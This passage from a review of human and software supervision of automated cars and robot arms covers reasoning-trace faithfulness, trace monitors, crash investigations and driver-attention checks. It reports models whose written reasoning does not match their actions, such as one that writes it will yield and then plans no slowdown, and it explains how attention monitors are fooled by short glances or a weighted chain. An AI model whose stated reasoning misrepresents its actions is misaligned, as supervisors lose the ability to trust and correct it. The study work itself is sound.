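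Foutter and colleagues caution that such scores don't prove that a trace determines the action. If it does, all the links should be consistent, but they could also be consistent if the planner chose its path directly from the images and wrote a matching justification for it. Rewarding consistency could produce more of these justifications.

To test this on rare events, the researchers used Gemini to add fires, wrong-way vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 driving scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's written reasoning was a suitable response in 16.9% of cases, and its planned path was in 15.4%. In 4.6%, both were suitable and the reasoning gave the hazard as the reason. The planner trained for consistency raised that last figure to 7.6%. The paper presents this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but it is a difference of about two scenes. None of the models had trained on AI-generated images, which probably lowered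 all the scores. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 recognised a cyclist and wrote that it would yield, which would have reassured a driver reading it, but it then planned to steer without slowing down.

### Correcting a car's reasoning

Karnik and colleagues, whose left-turn example showed a car changing its plan when they replaced its reasoning, also built software that makes such corrections automatically. The software, called TRUST, is a separate network that receives the same images as the driving model and the words written so far. It estimates the chance that the finished trace will be correct. If the estimate falls below a threshold, TRUST changes the odds of the next word. It takes the ten tokens that the driving model considers most likely and gives each a new weight:

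new weight ∝ original probability × e^(β × (score − average score))

The score is TRUST's estimate of the log-odds that the trace will end up correct if that token comes next, and β sets the strength of the correction. For driving, β was 15. Suppose the model gives "accelerate" a probability of 0.6 and "decelerate" 0.3, and the score for "decelerate" is higher by 0.2. The correction multiplies the odds of "decelerate" over "accelerate" by e³, or about 20. If those were the only two candidates, the model would write "decelerate" 91% of the time.

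On 730 traces from Alpamayo 1.5, TRUST raised the share of correct ones from 75.9% to 90.0%. It corrected 76.1% of the wrong traces but introduced errors into 5.6% of the correct ones. The researchers then ran 888 simulated drives with and without TRUST, and separately examined the 300 in which the uncorrected model strayed more than 30 metres from the reference path. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

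| Simulated drives | Number | Collisions without TRUST | Collisions with TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strayed more than 30 m without TRUST | 300 | 46 | 32 |
| All others | 588 | 98 | 104 |
| Total | 888 | 144 | 136 |

With TRUST, collisions fell by 30.4% in the 300 hard drives, meaning those where the car wandered. That drop was statistically significant. Without TRUST, these drives had no more collisions than the rest. Over all 888 drives, collisions fell by only eight because the other drives had six more with TRUST than without it, and this overall drop was not statistically significant.

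Choosing drives because one method did badly on them also makes any other method look better, since part of a bad result is usually bad luck. Karnik and colleagues also tested a method that let the model write four complete traces and used TRUST only to choose the best. This method could have benefited from luck in the same way, but it had 46 collisions in the hard drives, as many as the uncorrected model. So luck alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

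The car did act on its corrected written reasoning. In the difficult drives, the number of statements about slowing, stopping or yielding rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total speed lost after them nearly tripled. These results don't show whether the car became safer because its reasoning was correct or because it wrote about braking more often, since writing about a hazard at every corner might also reduce collisions.

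In these results, a trace counts as correct if an AI judge approved it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 labelled the traces that TRUST learned from and also scored the results, so TRUST may partly have learned to produce what that judge approves. The judge saw four camera images from a single instant. The researchers dropped traces it marked as unclear, which removed many claims about movement and distant lanes from the count. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judged a sample of 100 scenes, the share of correct traces rose from 67.8% to 79.5% with TRUST, a gain similar to the one Claude found but from a lower start. TRUST detected 71.2% of wrong traces by GPT-5.6 Sol's labels, compared with 86.4% by Claude's.

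TRUST also made each planning step about 81% slower. A step took 2.27 seconds on a data-centre chip, long enough for a car at 30 metres per second to travel 68 metres.

### Correcting a robot arm's reasoning

Karnik and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepThinkVLA, the robot-arm model that often misjudged whether it was holding something. TRUST raised the share of correct claims about the gripper by about 21 percentage points, to 90.2%, and the share of correct choices about what to do next by about 17 points, to 85.9%. Yet the arm completed 78.26% of 1,509 simulated tasks with the corrections and 78.86% without them. The corrections turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

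The arm had room to improve, and the corrected claims were the ones that should matter most for picking things up. The problem was that the gripper rarely followed the written reasoning. When an uncorrected trace included an intention to grasp or release, the gripper moved accordingly in the next ten steps 9.0% of the time, did the opposite 14.9% of the time, and barely moved in the remaining 76.1%. Some of the cases with little movement are harmless, since the trace may mention grasping a bowl while the arm is still travelling towards it. The release statements are harder to explain, because the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened after them.

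The researchers then replaced the traces outright in 100 tasks.

| Text given to the robot arm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Its own trace | 86% |
| A correct trace | 89% |
| Its own trace with the action reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| No text | 91% |

With 100 tasks, these differences could all be due to chance, and the test could have missed a real effect of up to about ten percentage points. But nothing suggests that the arm did better with a true account of its situation than with nonsense. The text still influenced the arm, though not in a way that followed from its meaning. Replacing it with gibberish changed the gripper's command in 22.2% of the affected steps.

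Checking the written reasoning of such an arm for errors therefore gives a supervisor only weak evidence of whether the arm is about to make a mistake. A supervisor who corrects an error in the text also can't be confident that the arm will behave differently.

### How the driving results fit together

Manalu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and driving are weakly linked, while Karnik and colleagues found that correcting a car's reasoning changed how it drove. Both can be right, even about the same model, because an effect one-fifth as large as that of blanking the cameras is modest but not zero. In Manalu's tests, Alpamayo 1.5 responded to changes of meaning more consistently than any other model.

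The experiments also differed in whether the edited text matched the images. Manalu's edits usually replaced the model's decision with one that the images didn't support, so the decoder received conflicting text and images. TRUST's corrections mostly brought the text closer to what the images showed, as in the left turn, where the yellow arrow was visible. A decoder that uses both should respond more when they agree. Nguyen and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They found that the text's influence on Alpamayo 1.5 depended on visual salience, or how much something stood out in the scene.

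Repeated planning may explain some of the remaining difference between Manalu's and Karnik's results. Manalu measured one plan at a time, whereas Karnik's car kept making new plans as it drove. If a sentence about braking makes one plan slightly slower, the car will be moving more slowly when it makes the next plan, so small effects can add up over a drive. Karnik's evidence that the car followed its written reasoning also concerns braking, while the poor agreement in Manalu's tests concerns left and right. Alpamayo 1.5's sentences may well be a better guide to its speed than to its steering, although nobody has compared the two directly.

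### Software that checks for the supervisor

People are bad at tedious work like reading every trace, so several groups have built software to do it. TRUST compares the trace with the scene, and Yu and colleagues' monitor compares it with the path. Guardian, built at the French research institute Inria, checks the robot's plans and results against camera images without using the trace.

Yu and colleagues asked language models to score how well a car's written reasoning matched its planned path. When given the path only as coordinates, the models often mistook a bend in the road for a change of direction. Adding the car's position relative to its lane helped all four models tested. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, then caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 4 of the 74 matching pairs.

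A mismatch between a trace and the car's path is also a useful sign of danger. Nine of the 100 pairs had unsafe paths. Seven of those paths didn't match their traces, and the lane-aware monitor flagged all seven. A monitor that checks for mismatches can't be expected to catch the other two, because the car did what its trace proposed. With the best judge, the monitor also raised an alarm for 18 of the 91 safe paths. These tests used traces that people had already found to be sound. On the road, a person or another system would first have to filter out the third that are unsound.

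Speed is another obstacle. One judging model took a median of 3.75 seconds per path and another took 30.5 seconds, while the car makes a new plan about every tenth of a second. Jev 1.14, a specialised model that returns probabilities without writing text, took about a tenth of a second but wrongly flagged 22 of the 74 matching pairs. Yu and colleagues ran these tests on recorded drives, so they can't say whether acting on the alarms would have made the car safer.

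*Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that has more time to check for errors, because a robot arm can pause. The system checks the plan before the robot starts, then compares images from before and after each step to determine whether the step worked. It caught 85% of bad plans and 76% of failed steps, while wrongly rejecting 8% of good plans and 9% of successful steps. It was best at detecting that nothing had happened (96%) and worst at detecting that the right object had ended up in the wrong place or state (61%). A householder would want to know about errors of this last kind, such as a pan set down beside the burner.

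Pacaud and colleagues had people examine 300 examples of the reasoning Guardian writes, and its verdict always agreed with the analysis just before it. They call this faithfulness, but it shows only that the text is consistent, because nobody changed the analysis to see whether the verdict changed too. When Guardian was wrong, the error began with a false description of the images 68% of the time on one set of tests, 75% on another and 93% on a third. Someone who checked only whether the argument made sense would miss most of these errors, and would have to compare the description with the scene to catch them.

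A real robot arm succeeded in 44 of 60 ordinary attempts across three tasks with Guardian, and in 34 without it. When a person moved or swapped objects partway through, the arm succeeded in 38 of 60 attempts with Guardian and 9 without it. Using the same underlying model without training on robot failures reduced successes in ordinary attempts to 28, so a poor checker can be worse than none. The robot received Guardian's verdicts directly and tried again, without a person having to decide whether to believe them.

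### How many alarms would be right

If the software alerts a supervisor instead, much depends on how often the traces are wrong. TRUST had a hit rate of 86.4% and a false-alarm rate of 10.3%. With p as the share of traces that are wrong, the share of flags that are right is

(p × 0.864) ÷ (p × 0.864 + (1 − p) × 0.103)

In Karnik and colleagues' test, 24.1% of traces were wrong. That works out to 28.6% of all traces being flagged and 20.8% being both flagged and wrong, so about 73% of flags were right. But the researchers chose scenes in which the model contradicted itself, and a car fit for sale should make far fewer errors.

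| Share of traces that are wrong | Wrong traces in 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.1% | 2,410 | 2,082 | 782 | 73% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 864 | 927 | 48% |
| 1% | 100 | 86 | 1,020 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 1,029 | 0.8% |

When one trace in a thousand is wrong, only one flag in 120 is right. If the car wrote one trace a second, a driver would get about three correct flags an hour and about 370 false ones, or one false flag every ten seconds on average. The flags would come in bunches, though, because successive traces resemble each other. For half the flags to be right at that error rate, the software could wrongly flag at most about one correct trace in 1,150, compared with about one in ten now.

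Better traces therefore make each alarm less likely to be right, even if the software works as well as before. Waiting for repeated flags helps somewhat. When Yu and colleagues required two flags in a row from one version of their monitor, the share of alarms that were right rose from 58% to 88%, but the share of mismatches it caught fell from 88% to 60%.

A false flag is much less disruptive when software handles it than when a person does, because the person has to look up, read, compare and decide every time. TRUST responds to a flag by adjusting the next few words, which usually does no harm to a trace that was already right.

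### Reading a trace on the move

None of these studies tested whether a person reading traces could stop a moving machine in time. People judged recorded examples with no deadline in Yu's and Pacaud's studies, and AI models did most of the judging in Karnik's and Foutter's.

Drivers seem unlikely to have time to read a car's reasoning before they need to act. The sentence in the left-turn example has 13 words and would take more than three seconds to read at four words a second, but the driver had just over two seconds to start braking. If the car generates a new trace with every plan, the sentence will also change many times before the driver finishes reading it. A remote assistant with a stationary vehicle, or a householder approving a robot's plan before it starts, would at least have time to read.

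A fair test would need two kinds of error that are rare in demonstrations. In one, the robot's written reasoning is true but its action is wrong, and in the other, the reasoning is false but the action is right. People who rely on the text would let the dangerous actions pass and interrupt the harmless ones. Researchers could compare their hit rate and false-alarm rate with those of people who watched the same machine without the text.

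## Drivers and safety drivers supervising cars

Drivers on public roads rarely have a reasoning trace to read, and nobody counts the errors they catch. Most of the evidence about how well they supervise comes from crashes, where investigators can sometimes reconstruct second by second what the car detected and where the driver was looking.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h), with one paid safety driver at the wheel. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report on the crash, lists how the software classified the woman from the moment it detected her.

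| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
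| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

With each change, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving sideways. It predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along her lane like other traffic. Uber had also not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

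The car did not brake hard even 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the car to hold back emergency braking for one second while the software checked the hazard or the safety driver took over. The car gave no alert when that second began. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the safety driver turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

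During that second the safety driver was the only protection left, and nothing in the car alerted her to this. Her tablet displayed the route and the car's movement. Uber also expected its safety drivers to wait until a collision was imminent before intervening, and not to step in just because the car had misclassified something.

An attentive driver would have had enough time, but not much to spare. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from the crash site, and the NTSB thought a driver might not have looked towards the woman before then. It calculated that the driver would have had to brake within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve to stop in time. This looks slightly too strict, because the NTSB seems to have subtracted the car's whole stopping time from the 3.9 seconds, although a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover at constant speed.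 The time-budget formula gives about 2.6 seconds. A driver with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds would have reached the woman's path at roughly 25 km/h instead of 63, and slightly later, so she might already have walked clear.

A camera in the car showed that the safety driver spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. The phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down for the final time six seconds before impact and kept her eyes there for five seconds.

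About 19 minutes before the crash, when the show was already streaming, the system alerted the driver that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. So while distracted, she responded promptly to a failure that came with an alert but missed a later one that came without an alert.

The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Complacency is a plausible explanation, since she had completed the same loop 73 times with the automation on, but people also use phones in cars they drive themselves. The evidence about Uber's oversight is stronger. Uber had cameras facing its drivers but rarely reviewed the video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked hers. Uber still caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy through such reviews between April 2017 and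 February 2018.

About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in each car, which allowed it to run more cars. It had switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving to avoid radar interference and conflicting brake commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with its braking system on, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

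After the crash, Uber put a second employee back in the car, monitored its drivers' attention in real time, kept Volvo's automatic braking on and limited its tests to 25 mph. Most of these changes make safety depend less on one person watching the road.

### Autopilot and the visible hazard

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed while an ordinary owner supervises. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the regulator's review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to be in use. That total overstates Autopilot's role. NHTSA attributed 165 of the crashes to another vehicle, found that 81 were unrelated or happened without Autopilot fully engaged, and could not determine what happened in 131.

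In 211 of the crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. These crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. NHTSA could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of them. It was visible for ten seconds or more in 19, for five to ten seconds in 40, for two to five seconds in 42, and for less than two seconds in eight.

With five seconds to avoid a crash, a driver braking firmly from 30 metres per second would have only two seconds to react, so some of those drivers might have crashed even if they had been watching. The 19 crashes with ten seconds or more are much harder to explain by anything other than inattention or misplaced trust.

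In the 135 crashes where NHTSA could identify the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all. Yet the drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing they were engaged. Fortune (2022) reported earlier in the investigation that many had their hands on the wheel, and that the emergency vehicles some of them hit should have been visible for an average of eight seconds.

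In another 111 crashes, the driver seems to have intervened without realising it. Turning the wheel hard enough switched off the automatic steering but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened within five seconds. Its engineers also found that Autopilot resisted manual steering and then switched itself off, whereas rival systems paused and resumed. This design discourages the small corrections that would keep a driver involved.

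In December 2023 Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot in the United States, about two million, to update the software. According to Teslarati, the update added checks when the driver turned on automatic steering and when the car was off the motorway or approaching traffic controls, and it suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention. The recall therefore addressed the driver's behaviour, not the car's ability to detect a stopped fire engine.

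NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, having identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse appeared to play a role. At the same time, it opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

### BlueCruise and Full Self-Driving

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways, and a camera checks whether they are watching the road. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-E cars using it hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people. NTSB (2026) found that neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

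In San Antonio, the driver was looking at the central screen, apparently for directions to a charging station. Jalopnik's *Drivers Behind The Wheel Of Two Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes* reports that, in the last five seconds, the camera recorded only two brief looks at the road, about 3.6 and 1.6 seconds before impact. The car had issued two audible alerts in the previous 30 seconds. The monitoring system detected the driver's lapse and warned him, but it did not restore his attention for long enough to avoid the crash.

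The driver in the Philadelphia crash was impaired by alcohol and probably using her phone, and she was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* adds that moments earlier another driver had noticed the same stopped cars and swerved around them, but then lost control and hit the barriers.

The NTSB blamed both drivers' overreliance on the automation. In the Philadelphia crash, it also faulted Ford for allowing the speed, since drivers could set the cruise control up to 20 mph over the limit. They could also turn off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise. Ford replied that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise (quoted in Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). Both positions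 can be true, because a system can work as its maker intended and still be very hard for a tired or distracted person to supervise. NHTSA's separate inquiry into BlueCruise was still open in March 2026.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also drives on city streets. One NHTSA inquiry concerns its use in fog, glare and other conditions that impair the cameras. NHTSA counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, and upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis in 2026. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes this as the step that typically precedes a recall and puts the number of cars involved at about 3.2 million. Fog makes the system's errors harder for drivers to catch, because it can hide a hazard from them as well as from the cameras.

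FSD includes software that should detect impaired cameras and warn the driver, but NHTSA found that it often gave no warning in common conditions. Tesla has written an update, but CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports that it might have prevented only three of the nine crashes. The inquiry was continuing on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

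Another inquiry, opened in 2025, covers 58 incidents in which cars using FSD reportedly broke traffic laws. The incidents led to more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries, according to *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026).

Condon mainly warns against reading too much into early crash reports. In June 2026, a Tesla drove into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that FSD was on, but the NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator hard. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three more deadly crashes from federal records, parts of which the public cannot read. A record that the system was engaged doesn't show whether the car made an error, whether the driver could have caught it, or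 whether the driver caused the crash.

### How a car checks that its driver is watching

Steering-torque monitoring uses a sensor in the steering column to measure how hard the driver twists the wheel. If the sensor detects no twist for a set time, the car gives escalating warnings. Because the sensor measures force, it can miss a hand resting lightly on the wheel, and a weight hung from the wheel can prevent the warnings. In 2021, engineers at the magazine Consumer Reports used a weighted chain to keep Autopilot running with nobody in the driver's seat.

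The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, published a trial of torque-based reminders in 2024. Fourteen people drove a Tesla for a month and covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. They received 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. About half came when the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel. Drivers learned to respond quickly, so fewer warnings escalated. But they also learned how long they could do something else between warnings, so the quicker responses don't show that they were watching the road more.

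Camera-based monitoring usually lights the driver's face with infrared, so it works in the dark. Software locates the eyes and head, estimates the direction of gaze and starts a timer when the driver looks away from the road. This measures attention more directly, but its effectiveness depends heavily on how the timer works.

Suppose a car warns its driver after four seconds of looking away, and any look at the road resets the timer. A driver who repeatedly looks at a phone for 3.5 seconds and then at the road for half a second would never get a warning, despite looking away 87.5% of the time. At 30 metres per second, the car would travel 105 metres during each look at the phone. In Tempe, 16 of the safety driver's last 23 looks down lasted less than three seconds, so a simple timer like this would probably have missed most of them.

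In letters sent in April 2026, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require systems that add up short glances away from the road over a longer period. It also wanted the systems to distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, which the Ford system could not do. The first change is fairly easy to program, though a strict limit would also warn drivers who check their mirrors often. The second may need a camera that can detect the phone, since the driver's eyes point in almost the same direction either way.

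Few cars on sale combined good monitoring with effective warnings when the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems in March 2024. Eleven of them, including Autopilot, FSD and BlueCruise, got its lowest grade, and only one, from Lexus, was rated acceptable. The ratings judged designs against the institute's own criteria, so they don't measure how many errors drivers caught.

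### Attention and crashes in everyday use

Crash investigations don't show how people ordinarily drive, so researchers also put cameras in cars and record weeks of normal use. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) gave 20 volunteers in Massachusetts cars to drive for a month. Ten of the cars had a Volvo system that combined steering and speed control. At first, drivers using the system behaved much as they did when driving manually. By the end of the month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

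The sample was tiny, but a single session in a simulator or on a test track would have missed this change altogether.

Drivers who look away more often may not crash more, because the automation may also prevent some crashes. In 2024 the IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, which analyses insurance claims, published comparisons of Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial automation and found no convincing evidence that it prevented crashes. Nissans with the system crashed less often, but the difference also appeared on slower roads where drivers would hardly have been using it, so other features of those cars probably explain the difference. By contrast, automatic emergency braking, which acts only when a crash is close and doesn't need supervision, has clearly reduced rear-end crashes.

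Carmakers' own figures look better. Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that Ford's drivers had covered a billion hands-free miles by the autumn of 2026. American roads average about 12 deaths per billion miles, and the two crashes the NTSB investigated killed three people. But BlueCruise works only on motorways, which are much safer than other roads, and nobody knows whether those three deaths were the only ones. The NTSB found that manufacturers often don't learn of crashes involving these systems, partly because no federal rule requires the cars to record the relevant data.

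Tesla's numbers have a similar gap. NHTSA reported that Tesla mostly receives data about crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or another explosive safety device, while only 18% of police-reported crashes set off an airbag. In a letter citing a Reuters investigation, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) called the analysis behind Tesla's claims for FSD weak and misleading. Overall, the evidence does not appear to show that partial automation makes driving either much safer or much more dangerous.

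### Monitors on board robotaxis

Robotaxi companies keep staff on board while they test whether a car can operate without them. When Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat. That person could watch the road but had no steering wheel or brake pedal in front of them, so errors were difficult to correct as well as to notice.

NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that a small number of Cybercabs, a newer Tesla model, began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 without permanently attached pedals or a steering wheel. A monitor riding in one would need some other way to stop it. NHTSA is examining how Tesla certified that the vehicle meets federal safety standards.

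NHTSA requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving, and journalists often use these reports to compare Tesla's robotaxis with Waymo's, which have no staff on board. The comparison is misleading while Tesla's cars carry safety monitors, because their crash rate reflects both the car and the monitor. If a monitor catches 80% of dangerous errors, removing the monitor leaves five times as many uncaught with the same software. To show how much the monitors contributed, the reports would need to include when a monitor intervened and how many miles the cars drove with and without one. Tesla has had the descriptions of its crashes withheld from the public as confidential business information.

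Many reported crashes also involve no error that a monitor could catch. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, and in 33 of them another vehicle ran into the test car. In one of the other four, the safety driver swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. This counted as a crash, although the driver may have prevented a worse one.

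Other errors do not appear in crash data. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed past schools. When the agency opened the case in October 2026, it had four reports and no crashes. A monitor who allowed this speeding every day would have a crash-free record until a car hit a child.

### Catches that nobody counts

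Crash reports record the errors that supervisors missed. When a driver brakes in time, the journey continues and usually nobody files anything. A crash rate therefore can't reveal how good the supervisor is, because it combines how often the car errs, how often the person misses the error and how often a missed error causes a crash:

crashes per mile = errors per mile × (1 − catch rate) × share of missed errors that end in a crash

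Suppose a fleet has one crash per million miles, and one in ten missed errors leads to a crash. Its supervisors then miss ten errors per million miles, but we can't tell from these figures how many they catch.

| Errors per million miles | Caught | Missed | Catch rate | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 1 |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 990 | 10 | 99% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 9,990 | 10 | 99.9% | 1 |

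NHTSA's finding that 82% of drivers braked late or not at all has the same problem. The sample includes only drivers who crashed and leaves out those who braked in time to avoid a crash, so the figure doesn't measure the miss rate for Autopilot users in general.

Uber's safety drivers must have caught many errors. Days after the Tempe crash, the New York Times reported that Uber was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between interventions in Arizona. At one intervention every 13 miles, the safety driver in that crash would have intervened about 60 times during her 73 earlier trips round the 11.2-mile loop. Many of those interventions would have been trivial, but the public record of her work is almost entirely about the intervention she didn't make before the crash.

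Counting interventions adds evidence that crash reports leave out. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, Fridman, Brown and colleagues (2019) recorded drivers of 21 Teslas and examined nearly 19,000 occasions when Autopilot was switched off. Drivers took over in situations the researchers classed as tricky about once every nine miles of Autopilot driving. They seemed to be watching well enough to do so, which suggests that crash reports alone may make drivers look less attentive than they are. But the researchers started from the moments when drivers took over, so their data would not show cases where a driver missed an error and was lucky enough to avoid harm.

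An intervention may be a false alarm rather than a caught error, as when the driver brakes for something the car was about to handle correctly. For years, California required companies testing automated cars to report disengagements, meaning the times when a test driver took over or the system switched itself off. The companies decided for themselves which events met the definition, and a cautious driver made the software look worse by taking over more often.

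Complaints and usage records provide a little more evidence. After reports of Teslas slowing suddenly for no visible reason fell from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and three in early 2026, NHTSA (2026) closed its inquiry. These errors didn't cause crashes, and people report such errors only if they are annoyed or frightened enough. For Summon, which moves a parked Tesla to its owner at low speed, Electrek quotes NHTSA's finding that a fraction of 1% of millions of sessions led to an incident. Data in this field rarely include the total number of uses, as these do, but a session in which the owner stopped the car just short of a gate would count as uneventful.

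Waymo has made the best attempt to count the errors that safety drivers catch on real roads. After a driver takes over, engineers can simulate what would have happened if the car had carried on. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports the results for 6.1 million miles in Arizona, almost all with a trained driver on board. The cars had 18 actual contacts with other vehicles, people or objects, and the simulations predicted 29 more if the drivers had not intervened, or about one prevented contact every 210,000 miles.

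In California in 2019, Waymo reported one disengagement about every 13,000 miles. If the two states were comparable, which is a rough assumption, about one in 16 reported disengagements prevented a contact, and the rest were precautions, false alarms or minor faults.

Waymo's safety drivers probably caught more than 62% (29 of 47) of the errors they could have caught, because the 47 include actual contacts, many of which involved another driver running into the Waymo car from behind. However, the simulations were Waymo's own and depended on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted. The safety drivers were also trained employees working under company supervision, so even a reliable figure for them would not apply to ordinary owners of partly automated cars.

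## Remote assistants who answer a robotaxi's questions

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers without a safety driver. If the software can't interpret a scene, it can send a question to a remote assistant in an operations centre. Unlike safety drivers, assistants don't have to watch for errors through hours of uneventful driving, but they usually see only the problems the software has already detected.

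In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies to ask how they use remote assistants. His office published the replies in one file, which begins with *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Aurora runs driverless trucks, and the other six (May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) work on passenger vehicles.

### From question to answer

The details differ between companies, but an exchange usually has five steps.

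1. The software detects a difficulty, such as a blocked lane or an unusual signal. Waymo says its cars also send questions when they could carry on confidently, as an extra check.
2. The vehicle slows or stops if it needs to. Motional's vehicles are usually stationary or moving very slowly during an exchange.
3. The vehicle sends a question with camera images, and sometimes a proposed plan. At Waymo, the question goes to any free assistant who has a certificate for that type of request.
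4. The assistant answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another path.
5. The vehicle's software compares the answer with what its sensors show at that moment, then follows, delays or rejects it.

A Motional car stuck in a crowded pick-up area might propose waiting, and the assistant might instead suggest two lane changes to get round the crowd. In a case described in Waymo's letter, an assistant suggested a path, but the car held back because a cyclist was about to ride into that path. An exchange typically lasts seconds, after which the assistant can help another car. Waymo adds that its software resolves most of its questions before anyone answers, so counting requests would exaggerate how much the cars depend on people.

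The questions change as the software improves. Motional says unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote exchanges in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. These shares don't show whether the total number of exchanges fell, but they suggest that assistants now spend most of their time on other problems.

Zoox's assistants can see what the car intends to do, which gives them an advantage over drivers, who often can't tell whether a car is about to brake. But assistants may approve a bad plan when the software proposes one, as many people accepted wrong recommendations in Skitka's flight experiment.

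### Advice and remote driving

An assistant only advises the vehicle's software, whereas a remote driver controls the vehicle directly. Six of the seven companies say their staff do not drive vehicles remotely.

Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely as a last resort, for instance to move it out of a dangerous position. They can take control of a car that is stopped or nearly stopped and drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a more limited tool for a car stranded beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained employee can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo said in February 2026 that nobody had used the tool outside training.

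*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a network delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car moving at 10 mph covers 1.3 metres, and one moving at 67 mph covers nine. The companies gave Markey's staff quite different figures for remote assistance. A dash marks a figure that the report doesn't give.

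| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | – | – |

Markey's office objects that each company has in effect set its own safety threshold, because no research or federal standard establishes how much delay is too much for remote assistance. It also criticises Waymo for employing about half of its assistants in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Waymo replies that it trains them in the road rules of the places where its cars operate, and that only US staff handle complex emergencies.

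Network delay probably matters much less for answering questions than the report implies. If an assistant takes five seconds to look and reply, a round trip to the Philippines adds about half a second to the wait, and one to a US centre adds 0.3 seconds. But a traffic light can change during those five seconds, so the answer may be wrong by the time the car acts on it.

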